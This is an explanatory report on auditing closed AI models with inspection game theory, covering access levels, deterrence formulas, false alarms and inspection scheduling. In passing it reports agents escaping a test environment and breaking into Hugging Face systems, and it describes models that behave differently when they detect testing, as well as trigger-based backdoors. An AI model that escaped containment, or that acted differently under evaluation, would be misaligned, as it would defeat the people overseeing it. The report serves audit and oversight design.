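# Designing inspections of closed AI models when developers control access

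## Inspecting a model whose owner controls the access

In an AI audit, people from outside the company that built a model examine the model or the company. They check whether the model does harmful things and whether the company's statements about the model's safety are true. The most capable models are closed, meaning that outsiders need the developer's permission to see the training data, internal records and weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's responses). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are examples. Anyone can pay to use a closed model and learn from its responses, but an auditor who wants to see more than a customer can needs the consent of the company being audited.

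Weapons inspectors have worked under similar constraints for decades, and their work led to a branch of game theory that studies inspection games. In these games, an inspector with limited resources chooses how often and how thoroughly to look, while the inspected party chooses whether to break the rules. The aim is to find how much inspection is needed so that the inspected party expects to lose by hiding a violation. For closed AI models, that amount depends largely on the terms of access.

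### What the developer decides

A developer that lets auditors in still decides which model they see, how deeply they may examine it, when they start, how long they have, and what they may publish. Most of these decisions mattered in an inquiry into a 2026 breach, in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

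The choice of model matters because a developer runs many at once, such as the public product, internal research versions, previews for partners, and variants for particular customers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of audits that cover only the most visible or best-behaved system. Such an audit's findings may be correct about that system but still mislead readers about the company.

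An audit can also fail because it comes too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often received the final version of a model shortly before its public release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a stake in the argument because it is moving into the closer kind of evaluation it recommends, but the point about timing holds regardless.

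Evaluators who have three weeks or less with a model usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they fall back on tools they already have. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

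Publication is the most openly disputed of the five. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, weeks after both had promised them editorial freedom. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details, does not want to approve whole reports, and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators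 to have full editorial control and for openness about the access they had.

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. An outsider reading a redacted report cannot easily tell why a passage was cut.

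### How deep the access goes

Software testers sort access by how much of a system's inside they can see, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied their terms to AI:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors write inputs and read the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
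- **White-box access** opens the whole model: weights, activations, and gradients, which tell an auditor how the output would shift if someone nudged each weight. It also includes the freedom to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further.

Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

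Papers draw the boundaries between these terms differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, and count it as white-box only when the auditor also changes the training objective. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of the tools the auditors had as well as the label.

Deeper access matters because auditors cannot try every input, and some failures appear only on rare ones. A backdoor, for instance, is a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, so auditors who never enter the trigger will not see it. Casper and colleagues add that a dishonest developer who knows which black-box tests are coming can adjust the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. How much more auditors find with deeper access varies with the task and has to be measured by experiment.

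A separate kind of access covers the company's documents, logs and staff rather than the model. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access and include source code, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with employees. This access may be more useful than any access to the weights for catching concealment, because tests can show that a model behaves badly, but an auditor will usually need a document or a witness to show that the developer knew.

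Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, before release: versions saved during training, a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning, the option to switch filters off | Topics in and left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, the developer's assertions about its own tests, a list of safeguards and figures on how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk |
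| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the auditor's data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the safety filters' verdicts | Tool configurations and settings in use, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the result |

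Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU Code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. They match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change. Even AL1, whose information they call "minimal", gives evaluators more than some have received, as the week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

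Deeper access exposes more secrets, and an evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a scheme to limit this exposure, in which the auditor writes code against mock data and submits it to the owner, who runs it on the real system if they approve the question. The auditor receives only the answer. This protects the owner well but lets them veto questions. Arms control has a stricter arrangement, managed access, in which the inspected party may shield its secrets but must still allow the inspectors to answer their question. Another response is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside auditor who works within the developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving such access in October 2026 to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates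 AI models.

### Why a harmful behaviour stays hidden

A model's harmful behaviour can remain unknown to the public in three ways, and a penalty affects each very differently.

The developer may know of a problem and conceal it, whether the problem is harmful behaviour or a broken commitment. Ordinary audits have the most trouble catching concealment, and an audit that is quite good at finding honest mistakes may be nearly useless against a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues borrow the distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing, and grade audits by four "assurance levels". Audits at the lowest level typically take a few weeks, and the auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second level, months of work with grey-box access, internal documents and interviews can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked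 results, but not sophisticated fraud. Auditors would catch most concealment only at the third level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

A developer may also fail to disclose a safety problem because it never looked for one. In that case, an outside test can do a lot of good at little cost. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. A duty to test helps here. A penalty for concealment does not, and it could even do harm, because a company penalized only for hiding known problems has a reason not to look for them.

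In the remaining case, the model itself behaves differently when someone tests it. It may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This worry motivates *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend) of a leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested. Developers typically measure this awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for such remarks, which misses any awareness the tested model does not put into words. How much awareness changes behaviour is unsettled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment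 in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another, on models with public weights, in which the effect on answers was small at most.

Deterrence directly affects only concealment, because a threat works on someone who knows what they are hiding and can weigh the consequences. But an unintended difference in a model's behavior can become concealment if the developer discovers that the model behaves better under test and keeps quiet about it.

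### When concealment stops paying

Take a developer that knows of a violation and is about to release the model. Four quantities decide whether hiding it is worthwhile:

- **q**, the audit frequency: the probability that an audit takes place for a given release (or in a given period).
- **d**, the detection probability: the probability that an audit, once it takes place, finds a violation that exists.
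- **G**, the gain from concealing, for instance the revenue from releasing on time instead of stopping to fix the problem.
- **L**, the loss if caught: fines, cancelled contracts, damaged reputation.

Set the payoff from coming clean at zero. A developer that conceals collects G, and the auditors catch it with probability q × d, at a cost of L. Its expected payoff is G − q × d × L. Concealment is unprofitable when that figure is negative:

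q × d × L > G

This simplest form of the deterrence condition assumes that the developer keeps G even if caught, as it would if the sales had already gone through. It also assumes that the developer cares only about the average outcome and that auditors never accuse a developer who has complied. If they sometimes do, complying also carries a risk, and deterrence depends on the gap between d and the false alarm rate, a, the probability that an audit accuses a compliant developer.

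For example, if G is $100 million and L is $1 billion, q × d must exceed 0.1. If auditors use a shallow audit that finds a hidden violation one time in five (d = 0.2), they have to examine more than half of all releases (q > 0.5). If they use a deep audit that finds it four times in five (d = 0.8), they have to examine more than one release in eight (q > 0.125). If the developer also had to give up the gain when caught, the threshold for q × d would fall from 0.1 to about 0.09.

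Auditing more often can make up for a weak audit only to a point. Since q cannot exceed 1, an audit with d of 0.1 or less never deters at these stakes, even if auditors examine every release. Deterrence then requires a better audit or a heavier penalty.

The condition also assumes that the developer cannot tell which releases auditors will pick. If it can, auditing an average of one release in eight constrains the developer only on the release it knows will be inspected, and not on the other seven. Under voluntary auditing, the developer knows which releases will be audited because it invites the auditors. The theory's remedy is inspector leadership, in which the inspector first announces a randomized plan and is bound to follow it. Determining whether an inspector without such a commitment would keep auditing often enough requires equilibrium analysis.

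Each of the developer's five choices affects either d or L. Depth, duration and the choice of model affect d, which is zero if the violation is in a system the auditors never see. Timing also affects d, since a problem from early in development may leave no trace in the final version. Control over publication affects L, because a finding that nobody outside the company reads costs it little. Suppose redaction spares the developer the whole loss in half the cases where auditors catch it. The expected loss on being caught falls to $500 million, and q × d must now exceed 0.2. The deep audit then has to cover more than one release in four instead of one in eight, and the shallow audit no longer deters the developer even if auditors carry it out on every release.

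## What game theory says about deterring concealment

In the deterrence condition, q × d × L > G, the audit frequency q is fixed. But audits cost money, so an auditor who expects to find nothing has a reason to skip one, and a developer can foresee that. Game theory studies choices like these, where each side's best move depends on what the other does. According to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, serious work on inspection began in the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of how to verify disarmament.

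### The one-shot inspection game

In the simplest version, one developer is about to release one model. The developer either complies or conceals a violation, and the auditor either audits or does not. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The auditor's payoffs involve two new quantities, the cost of an audit, c, and the harm to the public from a concealed violation that the auditor does not catch, B. The auditor counts that harm as its own loss.

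| | Developer complies | Developer conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor audits** | Developer: 0. Auditor: −c | Developer: G − dL. Auditor: −c − (1 − d)B |
| **Auditor stays away** | Developer: 0. Auditor: 0 | Developer: G. Auditor: −B |

Suppose the certainty of an audit would deter concealment (dL > G) and auditing a known violator is worth the cost (dB > c). Then no pair of definite choices is stable. If the auditor always audits, the developer complies. But auditing a compliant developer wastes money, so the auditor stops, the developer starts concealing, and the auditor has a reason to resume. In the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), both sides choose at random.

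A player will randomize only if both options are worth the same to it, so each side's odds must make the other side indifferent between its two options.

- The developer gets 0 from complying and G − q × d × L from concealing. These are equal when **q = G / (dL)**.
- Let v be the probability that the developer conceals. An audit then prevents expected harm of v × d × B and costs c. These are equal when **v = c / (dB)**.

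In the earlier illustration, with G at $100 million, L at $1 billion and the deep audit (d = 0.8), the auditor examines one release in eight. If an audit costs $2 million and an uncaught violation does $50 million of harm, the developer conceals on one release in twenty. If it concealed less often, audits would no longer be worth $2 million each and the auditor would stop.

Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the probability of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's figures roughly fitted that rule. In equilibrium the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare-dodgers often recognized the inspectors before being checked. The formula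 assumes that the inspected party cannot see a check coming.

### The paradox of penalties

The loss L appears in the formula for q but not in the formula for v. If a legislature doubles L to $2 billion, the auditor's equilibrium frequency halves to one release in sixteen, but the developer still conceals a violation in one release in twenty. Out of 1,000 releases, 50 still hide a violation, and the auditor catches 2.5 of them on average instead of 5.

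Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this argument about crime in general. The probability of rain doesn't depend on whether someone carries an umbrella, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who have their own reasons for patrolling or not. Tsebelis called treating the driver's problem like the umbrella problem the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". When a game has no equilibrium in definite choices, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behaviour, so a larger penalty changes how often the police patrol but not how often people commit crimes. Tsebelis found the same mistake in work on regulation and economic sanctions.

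Since v = c / (dB), making audits cheaper or more rewarding reduces concealment, even though it doesn't increase the number of audits. In the example, cutting the cost of an audit from $2 million to $1 million halves the rate of concealment. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) treats this result and the paradox as one "strategic incentive effect".

Critics objected more to the model's assumptions than to its mathematics. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Bianco argued that enforcement is a repeated game, while Ordeshook argued that the model needs more than two players and that the original paper contained technical errors. Tsebelis defended the analysis. In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. When both sides move at once,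 it holds only if the choices are discrete (comply or violate, with nothing in between) and the change in payoffs is small enough. In the example, the change would be too large if L fell below $125 million, because the developer would then conceal every time, even if an audit were certain.

The paradox also depends on who receives the fine. In Munich the transport operator keeps it, so the fine affects the inspector's payoffs as well as the passenger's. In Avenhaus's model, the equilibrium share of fare-dodgers is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves that share. An auditor of AI models that collected part of the penalty would avoid the paradox in the same way, but it would also have a financial interest in finding violations.

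*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) notes that many field studies failed to find less crime where punishment was higher, which the paradox could explain. But a laboratory study, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), concluded that penalties work because people don't reason as far ahead as the equilibrium requires. A company with a legal department may reason further than a participant in an experiment, so it would be rash to count on this effect with AI developers.

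A government that delegates auditing may not be able to see how hard the auditor works. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that observes only the number of offenders its agent catches. A low count could mean that strict monitoring has deterred almost everyone or that the agent has barely looked. Where several levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can get only the lowest of them from its agent, and raising the punishment can then reduce deterrence. The opposite holds for an agent with a strong personal wish to curb violations, from whom the authority can get only high levels of effort. This is an argument for publishing what AI auditors did as well as what they found.

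### Announcing the odds in advance

The equilibrium above leaves some concealment in place because the auditor decides each time whether to audit. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, changed the order of play by letting the inspector announce its randomized plan in advance. The other party cannot openly threaten to violate its obligations because it has already promised to meet them.

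Suppose the auditor announces a binding plan to examine 13% of releases, chosen at random. The developer's expected payoff is then 0 from complying and $100 million − 0.13 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or −$4 million, from concealing, so it always complies. The rate of concealment drops from 5% to zero, although the auditor examines only slightly more than the 12.5% of releases it examined in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In that game, the auditor's expected loss was $2.5 million per release, almost all of it harm from undetected violations. With the announced plan, it loses only the average cost of auditing, about $260,000 per release.

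A binding plan also removes the paradox of penalties. With a larger penalty L, the auditor can deter concealment with fewer visits, as most people would expect.

This result holds only if the auditor's commitment is binding. Once the developer is complying, audits find nothing, and the auditor would save money by quietly skipping them. If the developer suspects that the auditor will skip, the two are back in the simultaneous game. The auditor therefore needs something that removes the temptation, such as a legal duty to carry out the draw or a budget that it can spend on nothing else. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) observes that several international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has an inspection budget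 fixed by international agreement. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) accordingly leaves the cost of inspections out of the agency's payoffs, so the agency saves nothing by skipping them.

The inspection plan must be public, but the draw that selects which releases to inspect must stay secret. If the developer knows which releases will be inspected, it will comply only on those.

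An auditor that needs the developer's consent faces a harder problem, because a developer with something to hide can wait for the draw and then refuse. Let R be the cost of refusing. A concealing developer whose release comes up will choose the cheaper option, refusing at a cost of R or submitting to an expected loss of dL. The plan deters only if

q × (the smaller of dL and R) > G.

If concealment brings in $100 million per release and the auditor asks to examine one release in four, refusal has to cost the developer more than $400 million to deter concealment. Even if the auditor asks to examine every release, refusal has to cost more than $100 million, so bad press that costs the developer $50 million would never be enough. A rule that a developer who refuses may not release that model also fails unless the auditor selects every release. The developer loses the gain on the selected releases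 but keeps it on the others, so concealment still pays on average.

Consent therefore has to come before the draw, and preferably before the developer knows whether it has anything to hide. The penalty for withdrawing consent later has to be about as severe as the penalty for being caught. Maschler's inspected party couldn't openly threaten to break its promise, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can decline to renew the arrangement. In such a scheme, the developer moves first by setting the terms, and the auditor's announcement binds nobody. A heavy penalty for refusal also hurts compliant developers with real secrets to protect. Managed access would reduce that problem by giving them a way to consent.

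### When an audit can accuse the innocent

The analysis so far has assumed that the auditor never raises a false alarm, for instance by mistaking an innocent gap in the logs for a deletion. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of the statistician's hypothesis test. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the developer has complied, then decides from the evidence whether to reject it. Rejecting it wrongly is a false alarm, with probability a. Failing to reject it when the developer has violated is a miss, with probability 1 − d. Unlike in ordinary statistics, an opponent who knows how the test works decides which hypothesis is true.

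If a false accusation costs as much as a correct one, a compliant developer expects to lose q × a × L. A concealing developer expects G − q × d × L. Complying is better when

**q × (d − a) × L > G**.

In the running example, a deep audit with d of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 must cover more than 14.3% of releases instead of 12.5%. A shallow audit with d of 0.2 and the same false alarm rate cannot deter concealment, because even auditing every release only makes the expected loss equal the gain. An audit that flags guilty and innocent developers equally often has no deterrent effect, however large the penalty.

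It is harsh to assume that a developer loses as much from a false accusation as from a correct one. Avenhaus assigns false alarms a separate, smaller loss, which is more realistic where a second look can clear the accused. If a false accusation causes a loss of F, the condition becomes q × (dL − aF) > G. The simpler formula is the special case F = L, in which a falsely accused developer is never cleared.

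The auditor can partly control the two error rates by choosing how much evidence to require before making an accusation. Requiring more evidence lowers a, but also lowers d. Suppose the auditor combines its evidence into a suspicion score and accuses any developer who scores above a cut-off. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for compliant developers and on 2 for concealing developers, each with a standard deviation of 1. If G is a tenth of L and false accusations are as damaging as true ones, the figures are as follows.

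| Cut-off score | False alarm rate (a) | Detection probability (d) | d − a | Share of releases to audit, at least | Wrong accusations per 1,000 compliant releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.48 | 21% | 105 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 | 15% | 23 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 0.59 | 17% | 8 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.36 | 28% | 3 |
| 3.27 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.10 | 99% | 0.5 |

The cut-off of 1 makes d − a as large as possible and needs the fewest audits, but with it the auditor accuses 23 innocent developers in every 1,000. The conventional 5% false alarm rate requires few extra audits and cuts wrong accusations by almost two thirds. At the bottom of the table, the auditor looks at nearly everything and accuses only on overwhelming evidence. The best row depends on whether it is more important to avoid audits or wrong accusations. Avenhaus and Krieger make a similar point about nuclear safeguards,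 where a false alarm can have serious consequences for both sides. They write that medical and biological researchers can fix the false alarm rate by convention, but an inspectorate has to account for its consequences explicitly.

False alarms also harm the auditor who raises them, which can undermine compliance even if auditing is free. In Avenhaus's arms control model, inspections cost nothing, and the inspected state complies as long as inspections detect violations often enough and never produce false alarms. Once false alarms are possible, an inspector who faces a compliant state prefers not to inspect, and full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. This effect could be strong for an AI auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill for the next invitation and so has a lot to lose from a wrong accusation.

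The inspector can again restore compliance by announcing its strategy first. In Avenhaus's version, it always inspects and announces in advance which false alarm rate it will accept. The state complies if that rate is high enough to make the test likely to detect a violation, and the inspector's best choice is the lowest rate that still deters. The table's last row follows this logic. Avenhaus and Okada reach the same rule for inspections that gather evidence in several steps, provided that the timing of the alarm doesn't affect either side's payoffs.

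These models hold the quality of the evidence fixed, but a developer that controls access can degrade it. *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond* (Liu, 2018) studies an inspector who must reach a verdict on evidence contaminated by the inspected party's concealment. The inspector always uses a cut-off, as in the table, but the cut-off can move in an unexpected direction. An inspector who comes to care more about convicting the guilty than about acquitting the innocent may, in equilibrium, acquit more guilty and more innocent parties. A regulator that tells its auditors to be tougher may therefore not get more convictions.

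### Models built for AI

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how a government should pay private auditors of AI companies. Its model is evolutionary, so companies and auditors drift towards strategies that have worked well instead of calculating an equilibrium. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays auditors unless it emerges that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. Thorough auditors then keep their pay when their clients comply, while lax ones risk losing it. If the government instead paid a bounty for each unsafe company caught, thorough auditors would earn nothing, because companies learn which auditors are thorough and behave well in front of them.

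This scheme works only if an accident, a whistleblower or a second audit later reveals the violations that auditors missed. That may rarely happen when violations are well hidden, and if it never happens, the vigilant incentive is just a flat fee. The model also assumes that auditors can get access.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a narrower duty, that of removing people's data on request. Privacy law in the EU and China lets people demand that a company delete their data, but a model trained on the data is still influenced by it. "Machine unlearning" methods reduce that influence without retraining the model from scratch, but make the model somewhat less accurate. The operator chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, on a scale where 0 is complete removal and higher numbers mean more of the data's influence remains. The auditor chooses how many tests to run.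 One failed test counts as a violation, and the operator then pays a fine and has to unlearn properly.

Lin and colleagues stress that the auditor may do best to inspect less as deletion requests rise. More requests make thorough unlearning more expensive, so the operator unlearns less thoroughly, which is easier to detect. If a test costs 1 and the fine is 20, their formula for the auditor's best reply gives about seven tests when the operator's level is 0.2, where a higher level means sloppier unlearning. Those tests catch the operator 75% of the time. At a level of 1, three tests are enough to catch it 95% of the time.

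Less inspection here goes with worse compliance, and the auditor saves money because the violations have become blatant. The effect appears only when fines are high and requests are already numerous. In the simulations, inspection began to fall once requests covered 3.7% of the training data with a fine of 30, or 4.5% with a fine of 20. When fines are low, inspection keeps rising with the number of requests. Lin and colleagues note that China, which has heavy fines, has reduced the required frequency of audits, while some EU countries with milder fines have increased theirs. They offer the model as one plausible explanation, and the comparison can hardly support a stronger claim because these jurisdictions differ in so many other ways.

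Lin and colleagues also compare secret inspection plans with announced ones, and their findings qualify Maschler's. The auditor is always better off announcing its plan, but doing so removes violations only if the auditor aims to remove them. In their model, the auditor values both compliance and the surplus of fines over costs. If it puts enough weight on the surplus, it commits to fewer tests, and the operator unlearns less thoroughly than it would under a secret plan.

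Several assumptions favour the auditor. It knows how much accuracy the operator loses by unlearning and what share of the data people have asked to delete, and it has the best test mathematically possible. Its tests err independently, although Lin and colleagues note that tests on one model may well share errors. The main analysis also leaves out false alarms, which matter when a single failed test counts as a violation. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, an operator that had deleted everything would still fail at least one of seven tests about 30% of the time. An appendix allows for false alarms, and Lin and colleagues report that their main insights still hold. They calibrated their model on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, so the numbers are not evidence about large language models. The auditor also has legal powers of investigation, so the analysis does not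 consider whether the operator would consent.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to training, where the inspected party is an AI model rather than its developer. One model answers programming problems and another decides whether to flag the answers. In equilibrium, the penalty for a bad answer affects how often answers are audited but not how often they are good, as Tsebelis would expect. The paper's remedy is a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards as their behaviour changes. It reduced false answers on programming benchmarks by up to 52% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The controller can do this because it sets both models' payoffs and sees samples of what they do, which is more power than any regulator has over a developer.

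### The numbers the theory needs

None of these models uses measurements of what a real developer would gain by concealing or lose if caught. Avenhaus and Krieger show that, in inspections without false alarms, an auditor trying to deter concealment needs to know the ratio of the inspected party's gain to its loss, but not either amount in dollars. They also warn that in many applications people can estimate these payoffs only very roughly, or not at all.

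An error in the ratio of gain to loss changes the required audit rate by the same proportion. If the gain is a fifth of the loss instead of a tenth, the deep audit without false alarms has to cover 25% of releases instead of 12.5%, and an auditor who announced 13% would deter nobody. The leadership plan is especially vulnerable to such errors because it deliberately sets the rate just above the threshold. A cautious auditor would announce a rate well above the formula's result to allow for error.

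The ratio of gains to losses from concealment also differs between developers. A company in a close race to release may gain far more from hiding a problem than one with a comfortable lead. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should concentrate their effort where violating is most profitable. Officials may prefer a single standard for everyone, as the nuclear agency's administrators did. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that setting a target for the probability of detection is equivalent to reasoning about gains and losses for one state, but that this does not hold for several states with different incentives. When the administrators tried to set such a target anyway, the statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

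## What theory says about how often to inspect, and when

The games described so far involve one release and one possible audit. A developer that keeps changing its models can also choose when to break a commitment, and an auditor with a limited number of visits has to decide when to use them.

### A few inspections over many periods

Dresher (1962) analysed this problem for RAND, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products of a weapons factory or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

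In Dresher's game, an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, with m smaller than n. The inspected party (here, the developer) violates in at most one period and can count the inspector's visits as they happen. The inspector catches a violation only by visiting in the same period. The inspector scores +1 for a catch, −1 for a miss and 0 if the developer complies throughout, and the developer's score is the opposite.

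Let V(n, m) be the inspector's average score when both sides play optimally, and let q be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period.

- If the developer complies in that period, the game continues with one period fewer, and with one inspection fewer if the inspector came. The inspector expects q × V(n−1, m−1) + (1 − q) × V(n−1, m).
- If the developer violates, the inspector expects q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1.

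The inspector chooses q to make these equal, because otherwise the developer would pick whichever was worse for the inspector. Solving for q and substituting it back gives the recursion:

V(n, m) = [V(n−1, m) + V(n−1, m−1)] / [V(n−1, m) − V(n−1, m−1) + 2]

The calculation starts from two known values. V is −1 when periods remain but inspections have run out, and 0 when the inspector can visit in every remaining period.

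The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. If the inspector visits in the first period and finds nothing, the developer can safely violate in the second, so the inspector scores −1. If the inspector waits and the developer complies in the first period, the inspector can cover the second and scores 0. If q is the probability that the developer violates in the first period, the inspector's expected score is 2q − 1 from visiting first and −q from waiting. These are equal when q = 1/3, which makes the value of the game −1/3. The inspector waits two times out of three, because visiting early leaves the second period without an inspection.

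Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the game to several violations with different rewards and to penalties of different sizes. Let b be the developer's net loss from a failed violation divided by its gain from a successful one. Dresher's scores correspond to b = 1. In the running example, a developer that gains $100 million and loses $1 billion ends up $900 million worse off, so b = 9. For a single planned violation, von Stengel's formula gives the developer's expected gain as a share of what a successful violation would bring:

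C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For a year of 12 monthly periods, with inspections that never miss, the formula gives these figures.

| Inspections in the year | Developer's expected gain, b = 1 | Developer's expected gain, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% |
| 3 | 55% | 7% |
| 4 | 42% | 1.4% |

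When the penalty is heavy, even a small risk of a visit is enough to worry the developer, so the inspector can save visits for later. With one inspection and b = 9, the inspector saves it for December almost half the time.

The auditor's best probability of inspecting in each period depends on b and on how many periods and inspections remain. It does not depend on how many violations the developer plans or has already got away with, so the auditor can follow the plan without knowing what happened in the periods it skipped. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward for the violation. If violations differ in value and the fine is flat, the best probability depends on history that the auditor cannot see.

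Von Stengel finds that under inspector leadership, where the inspector commits in advance to its odds of inspecting, the developer complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. In this case, the percentages in the table give the probability that the inspector uses its last visit before the final month. With two inspections and b = 9, this happens in 22% of years.

The weakness comes from the fixed number of visits, which the developer can count down. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public randomizing device. If each month carries an independent chance of inspection just above 10%, the developer never reaches a month in which it can safely commit a violation. With the stakes in the running example, that is enough to deter violations and requires about 1.2 inspections a year on average. The auditor would make no visits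 in 28% of years and four or more in about one year in 40, so its budget must allow for the busier years. Pooling the budget across several developers would make the total number of inspections steadier.

### Known dates and random dates

Auditors can't catch a violation that ends before a known inspection date and leaves no trace, however good their tests are. For example, if they come every December, a developer could switch off an expensive safety filter in February and restore it in November without being caught, as long as no evidence of the change remains.

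Frequent visits can increase concealment if they are predictable. In a field experiment on illegal fish sales, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) found that vendors hid fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule, because they learned more from each visit about when to expect the next.

With random dates, the developer always runs some risk. Let audits arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and let each one find a current violation with probability d. Successful audits then arrive at a rate of λd, and the probability that none arrives during a violation lasting T years is exp(−λdT). The probability of catching the violation is therefore

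**1 − exp(−λdT)**.

With four audits a year (λ = 4), each with a 0.5 probability of detecting an ongoing violation, the chance of catching a violation that lasts three months (T = 0.25) is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 18 audits a year.

Deterrence requires much less. Suppose the developer gains g per year for as long as the violation continues, and detection ends it. The expected time to detection is 1/(λd) years, so a developer that carries on until an audit succeeds expects to gain g/(λd) and then lose L. Violating is unprofitable when

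λ × d × L > g.

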